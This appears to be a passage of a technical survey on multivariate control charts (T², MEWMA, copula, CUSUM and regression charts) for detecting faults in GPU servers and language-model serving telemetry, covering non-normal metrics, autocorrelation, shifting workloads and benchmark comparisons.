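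A GPU may also have several operating modes. If it idles at 5% utilisation half the time and runs at 90% the other half, its mean utilisation is 47.5% and the standard deviation is about 42.5 points. No possible reading is more than 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, so utilisation can never set off an alarm on its own. A reading of 47.5% counts as perfectly normal, even though it never occurred in the reference period and might mean that half the work is missing.

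Assuming the wrong distribution can therefore cause false alarms or make the chart miss failures. Operators soon notice false alarms, but they may not discover that the chart misses failures until after an incident.

Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, simulated ordinary T² charts on non-normal data. Charts designed for an average run length of 200 readings between false alarms averaged only about 42 to 58. The MEWMA chart also raised alarms too early, although it averages over many readings. The simulations used generic sensors, so the effect could be quite a different size on a GPU server.

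### Repairing the limit

The simplest remedy is to transform a metric before charting it. Taking logarithms makes the latency in the example exactly normal and gives the chart a usable lower limit. But it also raises the upper limit from 2.9 to 4.5 times the median latency, so a fault has to slow the service more before the chart responds. Nascimento and colleagues add that a transformed chart is harder to interpret because its values are no longer on the original scale. Transformations also help little with the error count, because a metric that is almost always zero will still have the same value almost all the time after any transformation.

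Averaging several readings also helps, because averages are closer to normally distributed than single readings. Chang and Ghafariasl regard four or five readings as enough if they come from the same distribution. That may be enough for a mildly skewed metric, but with one error per hundred readings, about 95% of five-reading averages would still be zero.

Another option is to keep T² and take its limit from data. The operator computes T² over a second healthy stretch, separate from the one used to estimate the mean and covariance, and sets the limit at the value that 0.27% of those readings exceed. This empirical limit works for any distribution but needs a lot of data. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred exceedances, or 37,000 independent readings, which is more than four days at ten-second intervals. (Neighbouring readings are usually correlated, so the real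 requirement is longer.)

A shorter stretch can still give the intended false-alarm rate on average. If the operator uses the largest T² among 369 healthy readings as the limit, the chance that the next healthy reading exceeds it is exactly 1 in 370, for any continuous distribution. That chance is an average over all the stretches the operator might have recorded, and for about one in seven of them, the chart's actual false-alarm rate will be more than twice the intended one.

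For a fleet that tolerates one false alarm in 5.76 million readings, no operator has enough data on a single machine. Extreme-value theory allows some extrapolation. Hydrologists use it to estimate thousand-year floods from a century of records. The operator picks a fairly high threshold u, which k of n healthy T² values exceed, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The limit for a false-alarm rate α is then

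limit = u + (σ/ξ) × [(nα/k)^(−ξ) − 1]

where σ is the fitted scale and ξ the fitted shape, which is larger for heavier tails. For the two Student-t metrics the correct ξ is 0.4. Setting u at the value that 2% of readings exceed gives the right answer for the fleet, about 1,515. But if the fit returned 0.3 with the same σ, the limit would be about 620, and with 0.5 it would be about 3,900. An error of 0.1 is typical when 200 readings exceed the threshold, which takes 10,000 healthy readings. Extreme-value limits are better than chi-squared limits for heavy-tailed data, but at fleet-wide false-alarm rates they are still rough.

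Rank-based charts handle non-Gaussian metrics by discarding the sizes of the readings. The simplest version records only whether each reading is above or below the healthy median. For any continuous metric, ten independent readings in a row above a known median have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the chart can use such a run as its alarm. This alarm can't come before the tenth reading, and a latency of 200 seconds counts no more than one slightly above the median. Metrics with many zeros produce ties, which invalidate the exact probabilities. Ranking each metric separately also doesn't determine how the metrics vary together, so a multivariate chart of ranks isn't automatically distribution-free.

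### Replacing the ellipse

Empirical and extreme-value limits correct the false-alarm rate of T², but its boundary is still an ellipse. If healthy readings form a curved or lopsided shape, an ellipse large enough to contain them also contains areas where healthy readings never fall.

Nascimento and colleagues propose a chart whose boundary follows the data. They first fit a distribution to each metric separately. They then convert each reading to its percentile and fit a copula, a function that describes how the percentiles of different metrics move together. The joint density of a reading is

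h(x₁, …, xₚ) = c(F₁(x₁), …, Fₚ(xₚ)) × f₁(x₁) × … × fₚ(xₚ)

where fⱼ is the fitted density of metric j, Fⱼ(xⱼ) is the percentile of the reading as a fraction, and c is the copula's density. The chart raises an alarm when h is too low. To decide how low, the program draws up to 100,000 simulated healthy readings from the fitted model and finds the density that only a fraction α of them fall below.

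If each metric is normally distributed and the copula is Gaussian, this chart is the same as a T² chart with known parameters. In a case study of brass-steel thermostats whose measurements passed normality tests, both charts flagged the same seven of 56 readings.

With skewed metrics the two differ greatly. For one of the larger shifts in the mean that Nascimento and colleagues simulated, the copula chart took 7.0 readings on average to raise an alarm. A T² chart took 98.9, even though the researchers had already corrected its limit. They also reversed the relationship between two metrics without changing either one's own distribution, much as a stalled GPU might pair high utilisation with low throughput:

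| Chart | Average readings until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Copula chart | 8.1 |
| MEWMA | 28.5 |
| T² with corrected limit | 48.0 |
| Separate chart for each metric | 227 |

For small, persistent shifts the MEWMA was faster, because the copula chart looks only at the newest reading.

The copula chart takes longer to set up than T². With 20 metrics and 1,000 reference readings, fitting took 43 seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for T². Refitting a separate chart for each of a thousand GPUs would take about 12 hours of computing, although the work is easy to divide among machines. Checking a new reading takes only about 20 microseconds. The chart also needs more reference data than one might expect for two or three metrics. With three metrics and 100 reference readings, its run length between false alarms was about half the target of 200, and with 250 readings it was 236.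 All the simulations assumed independent readings, and the case studies involved water samples and thermostats. The results are a good reason to try the copula chart on AI telemetry, but they can't show how it would perform there.

### The cost of each extra metric

Giving the chart every available metric can make a fault harder to detect, because each metric adds its own noise to T², whether or not it helps to reveal the fault.

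After a shift in the mean, the average T² rises from p, the number of metrics, to p + λ, where λ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the shift. If a fault moves one metric by three standard deviations, and that metric is uncorrelated with the rest, λ is 9 however many metrics the chart has. The control limit, however, rises with each metric added. The table assumes normal readings, known parameters and a false-alarm rate of 0.0027.

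| Metrics | Limit | Average T², healthy | Average T² after the fault | Average readings until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 2 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 26.9 | 10 | 19 | 7 |
| 38 | 67 | 38 | 47 | 24 |

The Server Machine Dataset, a public collection of recordings that researchers often use to compare detectors, has 38 metrics per machine. Separate charts for the 38 metrics, with limits wide enough to give the same overall false-alarm rate as T², would detect this fault in about six readings. T² is therefore the worse choice for a fault confined to one isolated metric.

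The comparison changes when the other metrics help predict the faulty one. If they explain 80% of its variance, the same shift has a λ of 9/0.2 = 45. The average T² after the fault is then 83, and the 38-metric chart will usually raise an alarm at the first reading. An operator should therefore add metrics closely related to those already on the chart, and monitor unrelated ones separately.

Software defaults can distort comparisons. *Multivariate Control Charts* explains that the R package qcc sets its false-alarm rate to 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p, where p is the number of metrics. This gives a rate of 0.0054 for two metrics and almost 0.1 for 38, or a false alarm about every ten readings. A researcher who used this default as a baseline could conclude that T² is too noisy to be useful, when the default setting caused the high false-alarm rate.

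### Estimating a large covariance matrix

The number of variances and covariances to estimate grows from three with two metrics to 741 with 38. With 38 metrics and 100 reference readings, the F formula gives a limit of about 135, twice the chi-squared value, and healthy readings have an average T² of about 63 instead of 38. With 1,000 reference readings, the limit falls to about 71.

Inverting S makes the estimation errors worse. If 38 metrics are truly uncorrelated and each has a true variance of 1, some weighted sums of them will by chance have a sample variance of only about 0.15 in 100 readings. T² divides by this sample variance, so it exaggerates ordinary variation in those sums nearly sevenfold.

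Metrics that nearly duplicate each other cause similar trouble at any sample size. If two power readings have a correlation of 0.999 and a software update changes how one of them is rounded, a discrepancy of 0.2 standard deviations between them is enough to raise T² to 20. Exact duplicates, such as used and free memory on a machine where they always sum to the same total, make S impossible to invert, and the operator has to drop one of them.

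Shrinkage is a partial remedy. It replaces S with a compromise,

S_w = (1 − w)S + wD

where D keeps the variances on the diagonal of S and sets all the covariances to zero, and w is between 0 and 1. S_w has an inverse as long as w is above zero and no metric is constant. With w = 0.2, the misleading variance of 0.15 rises to about 0.32. But shrinkage weakens real correlations along with accidental ones. In the GPU example it lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72, and the T² of the faulty reading drops from 45 to 16. The F limit no longer applies either, so the operator has to find a new one from data.

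Chang and Ghafariasl mention the more drastic step of assuming that the covariances are all equal or follow some other simple pattern. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but it poorly describes a server whose GPU power closely follows tensor activity and has little to do with disk use. They also recommend using principal components. With five components, the limit is only about 18, but the residual statistic Q needs a second chart.

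### How many reference readings are enough

Chang and Ghafariasl give the usual guideline of 100 to 125 readings for setting up a chart. That is optimistic even for one metric. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated three-sigma charts of single readings with limits estimated from reference periods of different lengths:

| Reference readings | Average run length, no fault | Standard deviation of run length |
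|---|---|---|
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 1,000 | 388 | 409 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |
| True limits known | 370 | 370 |

The average run length of 574 is higher than 370 only because of a few extremely long runs. With 100 readings, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. The run length is about 190 if the estimate is 7% too low and about 750 if it is 7% too high. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 readings. The charts needed about 2,000 to perform essentially as if the true limits were known.

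*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* describes a target that accounts for this spread. The operator chooses a minimum acceptable run length and the small fraction of possible reference periods allowed to fall short of it. For a fleet, that fraction is the share of servers whose charts will be unacceptably noisy.

More metrics make short reference periods much riskier. *On the Efficient Monitoring of Multivariate Processes with Unknown Parameters* reports simulations of a multivariate weighted-average chart, a relative of the MEWMA. The chart's limits were set for known parameters and a run length of 200, but the parameters were then estimated from 20 groups of three readings. The actual run length was 91 for two metrics, 36 for five and 9 for ten. With 500 groups and two metrics, it was 188. A textbook T² chart would do better than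 these figures suggest because its F limit allows for estimation error, which the simpler chi-squared limit does not.

Some charts are less sensitive to a short reference period. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) describes a CUSUM chart for the ratio of two variables in short production runs. With 25 reference groups, the run length was about 24 to 31, against a target of 30. The paper still recommends at least 100 groups when the target is strict.

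If a long reference period is impossible, the operator can correct the control limits. *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) provides corrected limits for small samples. It also shows that the run length after a fault depends on the means only through the statistical distance between their values before and after the shift, so an operator can study a chart by simulation without knowing the real covariance matrix, provided the data are normal. The correction brings false alarms back to the intended level, but it raises the limit, so faults take longer to detect.

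A server sampled every ten seconds produces 2,000 readings in under six hours, so collecting enough readings is rarely the main difficulty. But six hours of readings from a weekday afternoon include no night or weekend traffic, and the readings are far from independent.

### Faults in the reference period

A longer reference period is also more likely to contain a fault that nobody noticed. Suppose the GPU in the earlier example was stalled for a tenth of the reference period, with utilisation averaging 1.5 standard deviations above normal and throughput 1.5 below. The stalled readings shift the estimated mean towards the fault and lower the estimated correlation from 0.9 to 0.58. When the same fault returns, its typical reading has a T² of 7.2 instead of 45, so the chart does not signal.

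If a fraction ε of the reference readings come from one fault, the T² of a typical reading from that fault cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however severe the fault is. If ε is 0.1, the maximum is 9, which is below the chart's limit of 11.83. The chart therefore cannot be relied on to detect a fault that takes up more than about 8% of the reference period.

The operator usually cleans up the data by removing faulty readings that exceed the provisional limits. Chenouri, Steiner and Variyath (2009), in *A Multivariate Robust Control Chart for Individual Observations*, note that this works for a few very extreme readings but misses moderate ones. Several bad readings can also inflate the covariance, as the stalled GPU did, and so mask each other.

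They recommend estimating the mean and covariance with the reweighted minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the half of the reference readings that fits in the tightest ellipse, meaning the half whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then measures every reading's distance from the centre of that half, discards those beyond the 97.5% point expected for normal data, and estimates the final mean and covariance from the rest. It can withstand bad readings in nearly half of the sample, whereas a single sufficiently extreme reading can ruin the ordinary mean and covariance. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, by Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, reviews related techniques, including robust versions of principal components.

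With short reference periods, this protection requires a much higher control limit. No exact formula exists for the limit of the robust T², so Chenouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 reference samples for each combination of sample size and number of metrics, and fitted curves to the results. For five metrics, 30 reference readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, their curve gives a limit of about 166 for the most robust version, compared with about 35 for ordinary T². A version that tolerates bad data in up to a quarter of the readings needs a limit of about 51. At 100 readings, the limits are nearly equal, at about 25 for the most robust version and 24 for ordinary T². An operator with a few hundred readings and no more than ten or so metrics therefore loses little by using the robust estimate, which is a fairer baseline than ordinary T² whenever the reference data might contain faults.

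The robust estimate still fails on some telemetry. If an error count is zero in more than half of the readings, the program can choose a half in which the count never varies, and the covariance matrix then has no inverse. Healthy but uncommon workloads are a more serious problem. A server that spends four-fifths of its time answering short chat requests and the rest summarising long documents has two legitimate patterns of resource use, and the robust estimate may discard the less common one as contamination. The chart would then raise an alarm every time someone submitted a long document.

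## Metrics that depend on time and workload

The control limits and run lengths so far assume that each reading is independent of the one before. This is rarely true on a server. A GPU that is busy now will probably still be busy in ten seconds, because most of its current requests won't have finished. GPU utilization is therefore autocorrelated, but it can still be stationary, varying around a fixed mean with a fixed variance. A metric is non-stationary if its average is higher at noon than at midnight, or changes permanently when the operator installs a new model.

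An operator can correct for autocorrelation with a better covariance estimate or a different control limit. Non-stationarity is harder because no single mean and covariance matrix describes healthy operation.

### What autocorrelation does to false alarms

The simplest model of autocorrelation is

xₜ − μ = φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

where μ is the mean, εₜ is fresh independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Suppose every metric on a chart has φ = 0.8. With a reading every ten seconds, the correlation falls to 0.26 after a minute and to about 0.01 after three and a half minutes.

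How much harm this does depends on how the operator estimates the covariance matrix. Some charts of single readings use the differences between successive readings, because a jump in the mean during the reference period then spoils only one difference. For independent readings, a difference has twice the variance of a reading, so the operator halves it. For autocorrelated readings with true covariance Σ, the result is too small:

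½ Cov(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) = (1 − φ)Σ = 0.2Σ

The estimate is one fifth of the true covariance. T² uses the inverse of this estimate, so every T² value is five times too large. A two-metric chart with a limit of 11.83 then raises an alarm whenever the correct T² exceeds 2.37, which is the case for about 31% (e^(−1.18)) of normal readings. With ten metrics and the corresponding limit, the chart raises an alarm on 86% of normal readings.

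| Autocorrelation φ | T² too large by a factor of | False alarms, two metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 74% |

The ordinary covariance matrix avoids this error if the reference period is long enough. At φ = 0.8, though, the mean of 2,000 readings is only as precise as the mean of 222 independent ones. Matching the precision of 2,000 independent readings takes 18,000 readings, or 50 hours of telemetry.

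Autocorrelation causes additional false alarms in charts that accumulate readings. Independent noise mostly cancels out in a moving average, but autocorrelated noise cancels less because it stays on one side of the mean for several readings in a row. For a MEWMA with r = 0.1, an autocorrelation of φ = 0.8 makes the statistic about six times too large even when the covariance matrix S is exactly right, and roughly half of all healthy readings exceed the two-metric limit of 8.66. If a textbook MEWMA on ten-second telemetry produces too many false alarms to be useful, autocorrelation is responsible for most of them.

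### Charting forecast errors

The usual remedy is to forecast each reading and chart the error. In a vector autoregression, the forecast for each metric depends on the previous values of all the metrics:

x̂ₜ = μ + Φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ)

The operator estimates the mean μ and the matrix Φ by regression over the reference period, subtracts the forecasts from the readings, and runs a T² chart on these residuals using the residuals' covariance matrix. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the textbook limits apply again. For 38 metrics, Φ has 1,444 entries to estimate.

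This method can be slow to detect a lasting fault because each forecast starts from the latest reading, even if that reading is faulty. For example, a fault might suddenly raise a metric with φ = 0.8 by three standard deviations and keep it there. The residuals' standard deviation is 0.6 times the metric's, so the first faulty reading is five residual standard deviations too high and easy to detect. The next forecast already includes 80% of the shift, so later residuals average only one residual standard deviation above zero. If a three-sigma chart misses the first faulty reading, it takes another 44 readings on average to detect the fault.

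A slow memory leak never produces that large first residual. If memory use rises by 0.1 standard deviations an hour, the average reading reaches the three-sigma limit of a fixed chart after 30 hours, but the average residual takes 90 hours to reach the limit of the residual chart. A CUSUM of the residuals detects the leak much sooner than the residual chart, because after 15 hours the residuals average half a standard deviation above zero, a shift that a CUSUM detects in about 38 readings.

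Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner compared the two approaches on simulated data in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T^2 chart* (2025). They generated two or three metrics from a vector autoregression, set each metric's dependence on its own previous value at up to 0.7, and charted the means of 3, 7 or 15 consecutive readings. The textbook chart, designed for an average run length of 370 with independent readings, gave false alarms much sooner as autocorrelation increased.

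They then corrected the T² chart by working out the true covariance of a mean of n autocorrelated readings:

Σ_mean = (1/n²) × the sum of (n − |k|)Γ(k), for k from −(n − 1) to n − 1

where Γ(k) is the covariance between readings k steps apart. This chart has the intended false-alarm rate without any forecasting. The table compares it with a T² chart of residuals for two metrics with a dependence of 0.7, whose noise terms have a correlation of 0.9. The mean of each metric shifts by one standard deviation of its noise.

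| Readings per sample | Samples until the alarm, corrected T² | Samples until the alarm, residual T² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.4 | 227.9 |
| 7 | 64.7 | 121.2 |
| 15 | 33.8 | 49.4 |

When both charts monitored the same simulated data in samples of three, the corrected chart signalled first in 67.7% of runs and the residual chart in 27.4%.

Even with the right limits, autocorrelation slows detection. With three metrics and independent noise, a shift of this size took 3.1 samples of three readings to detect without autocorrelation and 35.8 with a dependence of 0.7. (The comparison is a little harsh. A dependence of 0.7 makes each metric vary 1.4 times as much, so the shift is smaller relative to normal variation.)

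The study tested a real T² chart, but under favourable conditions. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues assumed that the model was known exactly and that successive samples were independent, which would require gaps of about three minutes on the server in the example. Because the samples were separate, the residual chart probably also lost its best chance of detecting a fault, which is at the first reading after a jump. The worked examples come from a steel mill and a chemical plant, so the results support correcting the covariance matrix but don't show which chart suits continuous server telemetry.

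More elaborate forecasters can also stop detecting a fault that persists. In *ClouDens*, Doan, Islam and colleagues (2026) criticise older statistical detectors for assuming that the distribution of the data never changes. Their detector, built for telemetry from IBM's cloud, uses a neural network to predict the next reading from a sliding window of recent ones, and treats large prediction errors as signs of a fault. A persistent fault will soon fill that window, and the network may then predict the faulty readings accurately.

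Forecasting further ahead reduces the problem. If the autoregression forecasts a minute ahead instead of ten seconds, the three-standard-deviation fault at first shifts the residual by 3.1 residual standard deviations instead of 5, but the shift then settles at 2.3 instead of 1.

### How much AI workloads change

Vector autoregression assumes a stationary process, but recorded traffic from language-model services is far from stationary. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models at Alibaba. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. Within a day, a model's average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 and its average answer length by up to 1.46. Prompt and answer lengths did not move together. For one model, prompts grew 13% longer between midnight and the afternoon while answers became 18% shorter, so prefill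 work per request rose as decode work fell.

*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a global model marketplace, whose customers are spread across time zones. The traffic was still bursty. Depending on the model type and hour, the busiest 5% of seconds carried between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests. For small models, the distribution of requests per second could also change substantially from one five-minute window to the next.

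Workloads also change over months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform from April 2025 to April 2026. Daily and weekly cycles lasted all year, but newer models replaced those that dominated at the start. The number of models in use daily rose from under 100 to a peak of more than 400, and the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under 100. A reference period from spring 2025 would have been out of date by winter, even for the same hour of the week.

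Autoscaling, which adds or removes servers as demand changes, makes the number of requests a poor guide to resource use. Over two months, the request rate for one DeepSeek model stayed roughly constant while the number of active instances fell, because the platform scaled with the volume of tokens. The remaining instances also shared the load less evenly. A chart of the model's total GPU use would have drifted downwards without any fault, and the request rate would not have accounted for the drift.

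*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger mismatch in a two-week study of an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU power remained at 80% and utilisation only fell from 74.8% to 61.4%. Power per request was therefore at least four and a half times as high at night. A T² chart with a daytime reference period would flag this as a serious fault, since the GPUs appear to draw power while doing little work.

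Requests also differ in the amount of computing they need. Two models on that platform each received about 9% of requests, but their median GPU use was 4.9% and 65.2% of the largest model's peak. Prompt length doesn't fully explain such differences. *Denoising Surface* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order, and found that two sets of prompts with the same median length differed more than twofold in median computing time.

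Caching makes the computation per request vary even more. The median prompt on the agent platform was about 70,000 tokens long, and the median share already in the cache was 98.1%. A request at both medians needs prefill for about 1,300 tokens, while the 6.3% of requests with nothing in the cache need it for the whole prompt. Restarting a server empties its cache, so prefill times can jump right after a repair, even though the server is healthy.

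The type of work also affects how the metrics relate to one another. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports that coding agents read about 355 tokens for every token they write, compared with fewer than ten for chat. In tests of a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs, memory bandwidth limited chat, while agent workloads did enough arithmetic per byte to reach the GPUs' compute limits. Processing more requests together in a batch often increased chat throughput at batch sizes where agent throughput levelled off or fell as the cache filled. A server's covariance matrix therefore changes along with its means when it switches from chat to coding.

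### A new customer that looks like a fault

One of the Alibaba recordings contains a change in the request mix that an engineer could easily mistake for a fault. Nine hours into the recording of a model that accepts images and text, the rate of image tokens jumped while the rate of text tokens stayed the same. Xiang and colleagues traced the jump to one customer who had started sending many more images, all about 1,200 tokens in size.

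The server has to download, resize and encode each image before prefill can begin. Half of the requests to this model spent about three-quarters or more of their time to first token on these steps, and requests with little image content could get stuck behind image-heavy ones. On a chart of text tokens and response times, the new traffic would therefore look like a slowdown without extra load, much as a failing image encoder or a congested network link would.

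The T² alarm would be statistically correct, because this combination of readings had not occurred before, but the engineer would find nothing broken. Monitoring the image-token rate as well would help distinguish such alarms from real faults. They are probably common on services with a few dominant customers. For another Alibaba model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests, so a decision by one customer could shift every metric on the service.

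### A separate reference period for each hour

Capacity planners dealt with daily cycles long before language models existed. One method is Multivariate Adaptive Statistical Filtering (MASF), which *Clustering-based Anomaly Detection for microservices* (2018) credits to J. P. Buzen and A. W. Shum of BGS Systems. According to a description quoted in a blog post, *the 8th acmspec on international* (2017), the operator divides time into segments, such as 9 to 10 a.m. and 10 to 11 a.m., and sets limits three standard deviations from each segment's mean. Clustering can merge segments that behave alike. BMC's *Using MASF*, a manual for monitoring software that includes the method, describes plotting the difference between each measurement and its expected value.

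Despite its name, MASF is closer to a collection of three-sigma charts than to T². The survey *Performance-Aware Management of Cloud Resources* (2018) describes it as finding multiple sets of control limits. A true T² version would give each segment its own mean vector and covariance matrix. With a segment for each of the 168 hours in a week and 38 metrics, the operator would have to estimate about 124,000 variances and covariances. The operator could use one covariance matrix for all segments, but this would ignore changes in correlation like those between chat and coding workloads.

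*MSNM-Sensor* (2019) describes a tool closer to the textbook chart. The tool monitors computer networks with two multivariate statistics, D and Q, which correspond to the principal-component T² and its residual. It also updates its models, because normal network traffic varies with the hour, the day and the week.

Separate reference periods make sudden faults easier to detect. The agent platform's utilisation averages 74.8% by day and 61.4% by night. If readings vary around each average with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single reference period, half day and half night, has a mean of 68.1% and a standard deviation of 7.3 points. A fault that cuts daytime utilisation to 61% would then be only one standard deviation below the combined mean, but 4.6 standard deviations below the daytime mean.

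A slow leak also remains visible if the reference periods stay fixed, unless it follows the same schedule as the workload. *Abstract for Economics Colloqium* (2019) describes a CUSUM for weekly cycles and illustrates it with 12 weeks of session counts from a database server. Engineers routinely restarted that server between midnight and 1 a.m. If it had leaked memory all day and recovered with each restart, the leak would have occurred every day of the reference period, and each hour's average would have included it as normal.

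Twelve weeks is a long reference period for an AI service, but it includes only 12 Monday mornings. Time of day also predicts workload poorly on a global service with no daily cycle. It is often better to divide the data by operating mode, such as the model loaded, chat or coding, or the phase of a training job. A server that mostly answers chat requests but sometimes summarises long documents would then have separate reference data for each kind of work. The operator needs a reliable record of the current mode and enough healthy data from each mode. *Clustering-based Anomaly Detection for microservices* objects that MASF has no valid standard for a load that did not occur during the reference period, and the same objection applies to operating modes that did not occur then.

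### Reference periods that move

The operator can continually re-estimate the mean and covariance from a moving reference period, such as the last 24 hours, so that the chart adapts to new models and customers without anyone having to label them. In production at Twitter, Hochenbaum and colleagues ran their test on the last 14 days of each metric and emailed a report if the test found anomalies in the previous day. A T² chart could use the same kind of window.

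The drawback is that the reference period gradually includes more data from the fault. The table gives the average distance between the metric and the reference mean, in standard deviations of the reference period. It uses the earlier examples of a jump of three standard deviations and a leak of 0.1 an hour.

| Reference period | Just after the jump | Two hours after the jump | 30 hours into the leak | 90 hours into the leak |
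|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Last 14 days | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Last 24 hours | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A two-metric T² chart can miss a fault of any size once the fault fills about 8% of the reference window, so a larger jump doesn't stay detectable for much longer than a smaller one. This takes just under two hours with a 24-hour window and about 26 hours with a 14-day window. If nobody responds to the alarm in that time, it may stop while the fault is still there.

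During a leak, the moving mean rises with the metric, and the steady rise inflates the standard deviation. Once a steady leak has lasted for the whole window, the metric can't average more than √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the reference mean, however fast the leak is. The leak in the table stays at about 1.0 on the 24-hour chart until the memory runs out.

One remedy is to leave a gap between the reference period and the present. If the 24-hour window ends two days before the present, the same leak eventually averages 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. However, after a planned model release, the chart compares the new model with the old one for two days and probably raises false alarms throughout. An operator can avoid some of these by starting a new reference period at each recorded release. A second chart with a fixed reference period also helps detect leaks in metrics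 that should not grow over the long term, such as the memory use of an idle server.

Faults shift a median more slowly than a mean. *KISS methodologies for network management and anomaly detection* (2019) describes a method for network traffic that takes the median of values from the same time in previous weeks and raises an alarm only if the excess lasts for a set time. With five previous weeks, a fault must occur in three of them before the median becomes a faulty value. The median also takes three weeks to adapt to a permanent, healthy change.

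### Predicting metrics from the workload

An operator can measure the workload instead of inferring it from the clock or from recent readings. A regression chart predicts each resource metric from quantities such as the number of requests and their lengths, then monitors the differences between the actual and predicted values. With several metrics, the operator can run a T² chart on these differences.

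If the workload explains 90% of a metric's variance, removing its effect reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 times the original. The jump of three standard deviations becomes one of 9.5, and it stays at that level because the forecast doesn't use the metric's own recent values. The slow leak reaches the three-sigma limit after 9.5 hours instead of 30. The regression chart clearly beats the others on both tests, as long as the relationship between workload and metric stays the same.

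Regression can still mask a fault if the fault changes the predictors. Suppose that generating a token takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.2 milliseconds for each request in progress. With 100 requests in progress, each token takes 30 milliseconds. A fault that makes every step 20% slower at any given load keeps requests on the server longer, so more of them overlap, and each additional one slows the rest. If new requests keep arriving at the same rate and the server has room for them, it settles at 200 requests in progress and 60 milliseconds per token.

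A regression on the number of requests in progress predicts 50 milliseconds for this load. It attributes 20 of the extra 30 milliseconds to heavier work, although no additional users have arrived. A regression on the arrival rate still predicts 30 milliseconds, so its chart shows the whole slowdown. The first chart is better for measuring how much the hardware has slowed, and the second for measuring how much worse the service is for users.

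The predictions are also unreliable for workloads outside the reference data. For example, a regression fitted to text traffic would be unreliable after the image-heavy customer arrived. Some production detectors compare machines that do the same work, because this can cancel out shared changes in load without such a model.

### LatencyPrism

LatencyPrism, the Alibaba system that predicts how long each decode step will take, is a detailed example of a regression chart on an AI service. Du and colleagues evaluated it mainly on A100 GPUs running Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, with batches of 1 to 512 requests.

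A polynomial that predicted a step's time from the number and length of requests explained under 6% of the variance and was off by 35% on average. It fit poorly because the serving software overlaps computation with communication and other processing. A step takes about as long as the slower of the two, so the relationship between load and time has a bend in it. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, explained 96% of the variance, with an average error of about 6%.

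With every available input, the trees reduced the average error to 1.5%, but the researchers rejected that version. Its most important inputs came from a processing stage that runs at the same time as the decode step, so it had learned patterns specific to the software's scheduling and might have failed after an update.

For a step that takes Y milliseconds when the prediction was Ŷ, the system charts the relative excess:

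E = max(0, (Y − Ŷ)/Y)

The chart averages E over ten readings and compares the average with a three-sigma limit, which is calculated from the training data and capped at a fixed maximum. It ignores steps that are faster than predicted, so it would not detect a smaller model deployed by mistake.

The researchers injected faults and compared three alarm rules. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of faulty readings detected, and F1 combines the two into a score with a maximum of 1.

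| Alarm rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit, single readings | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.84% |
| Three-sigma limit, average of ten | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.59% |
| Fixed 15% limit, average of ten | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.00% |

The fixed 15% limit had the best F1 and no false alarms, though it reacted slightly later. Du and colleagues still chose the three-sigma limit because an operator would have to tune the fixed one for each workload. They acknowledge that the injected faults were large enough for a conservative fixed threshold to detect. The results are therefore good evidence for predicting latency from workload but weak evidence for the three-sigma limit. They do not show how well the system would detect a slowdown of 5 or 10%.

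The false-positive rate of 0.59%, or about one in 170 healthy readings, would also produce frequent false alarms. If each decode step is a reading and takes 30 milliseconds, a server would produce one about every five seconds on average. The moving average will make false alarms come in runs, so there would be fewer separate incidents. An operator with thousands of accelerators would still need a stricter limit or a rule for grouping alarms.

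LatencyPrism needs new data after a change of workload or hardware. On noisy production data, its predictions stabilised after about 1,000 samples, which took minutes to collect. It can therefore relearn after every model release, but a fault already present during those minutes becomes part of the prediction, and Du and colleagues note that the system may never raise an alarm for it.

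## Comparisons on recorded server data

Researchers can compare detectors by running them on the same recording of server metrics and checking the alarms against known faults. A common choice is the Server Machine Dataset, in which an internet company recorded 38 metrics on each of 28 servers every minute for about five weeks. The metrics cover processor load, memory, disk activity and network traffic. Researchers use the first half of each server's recording as the reference period and assume that it contains no faults. The second half has 327 labelled faults across all the servers, which last from two minutes to more than two days and make up about 4% of the readings.

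### A neural network and two simple scores

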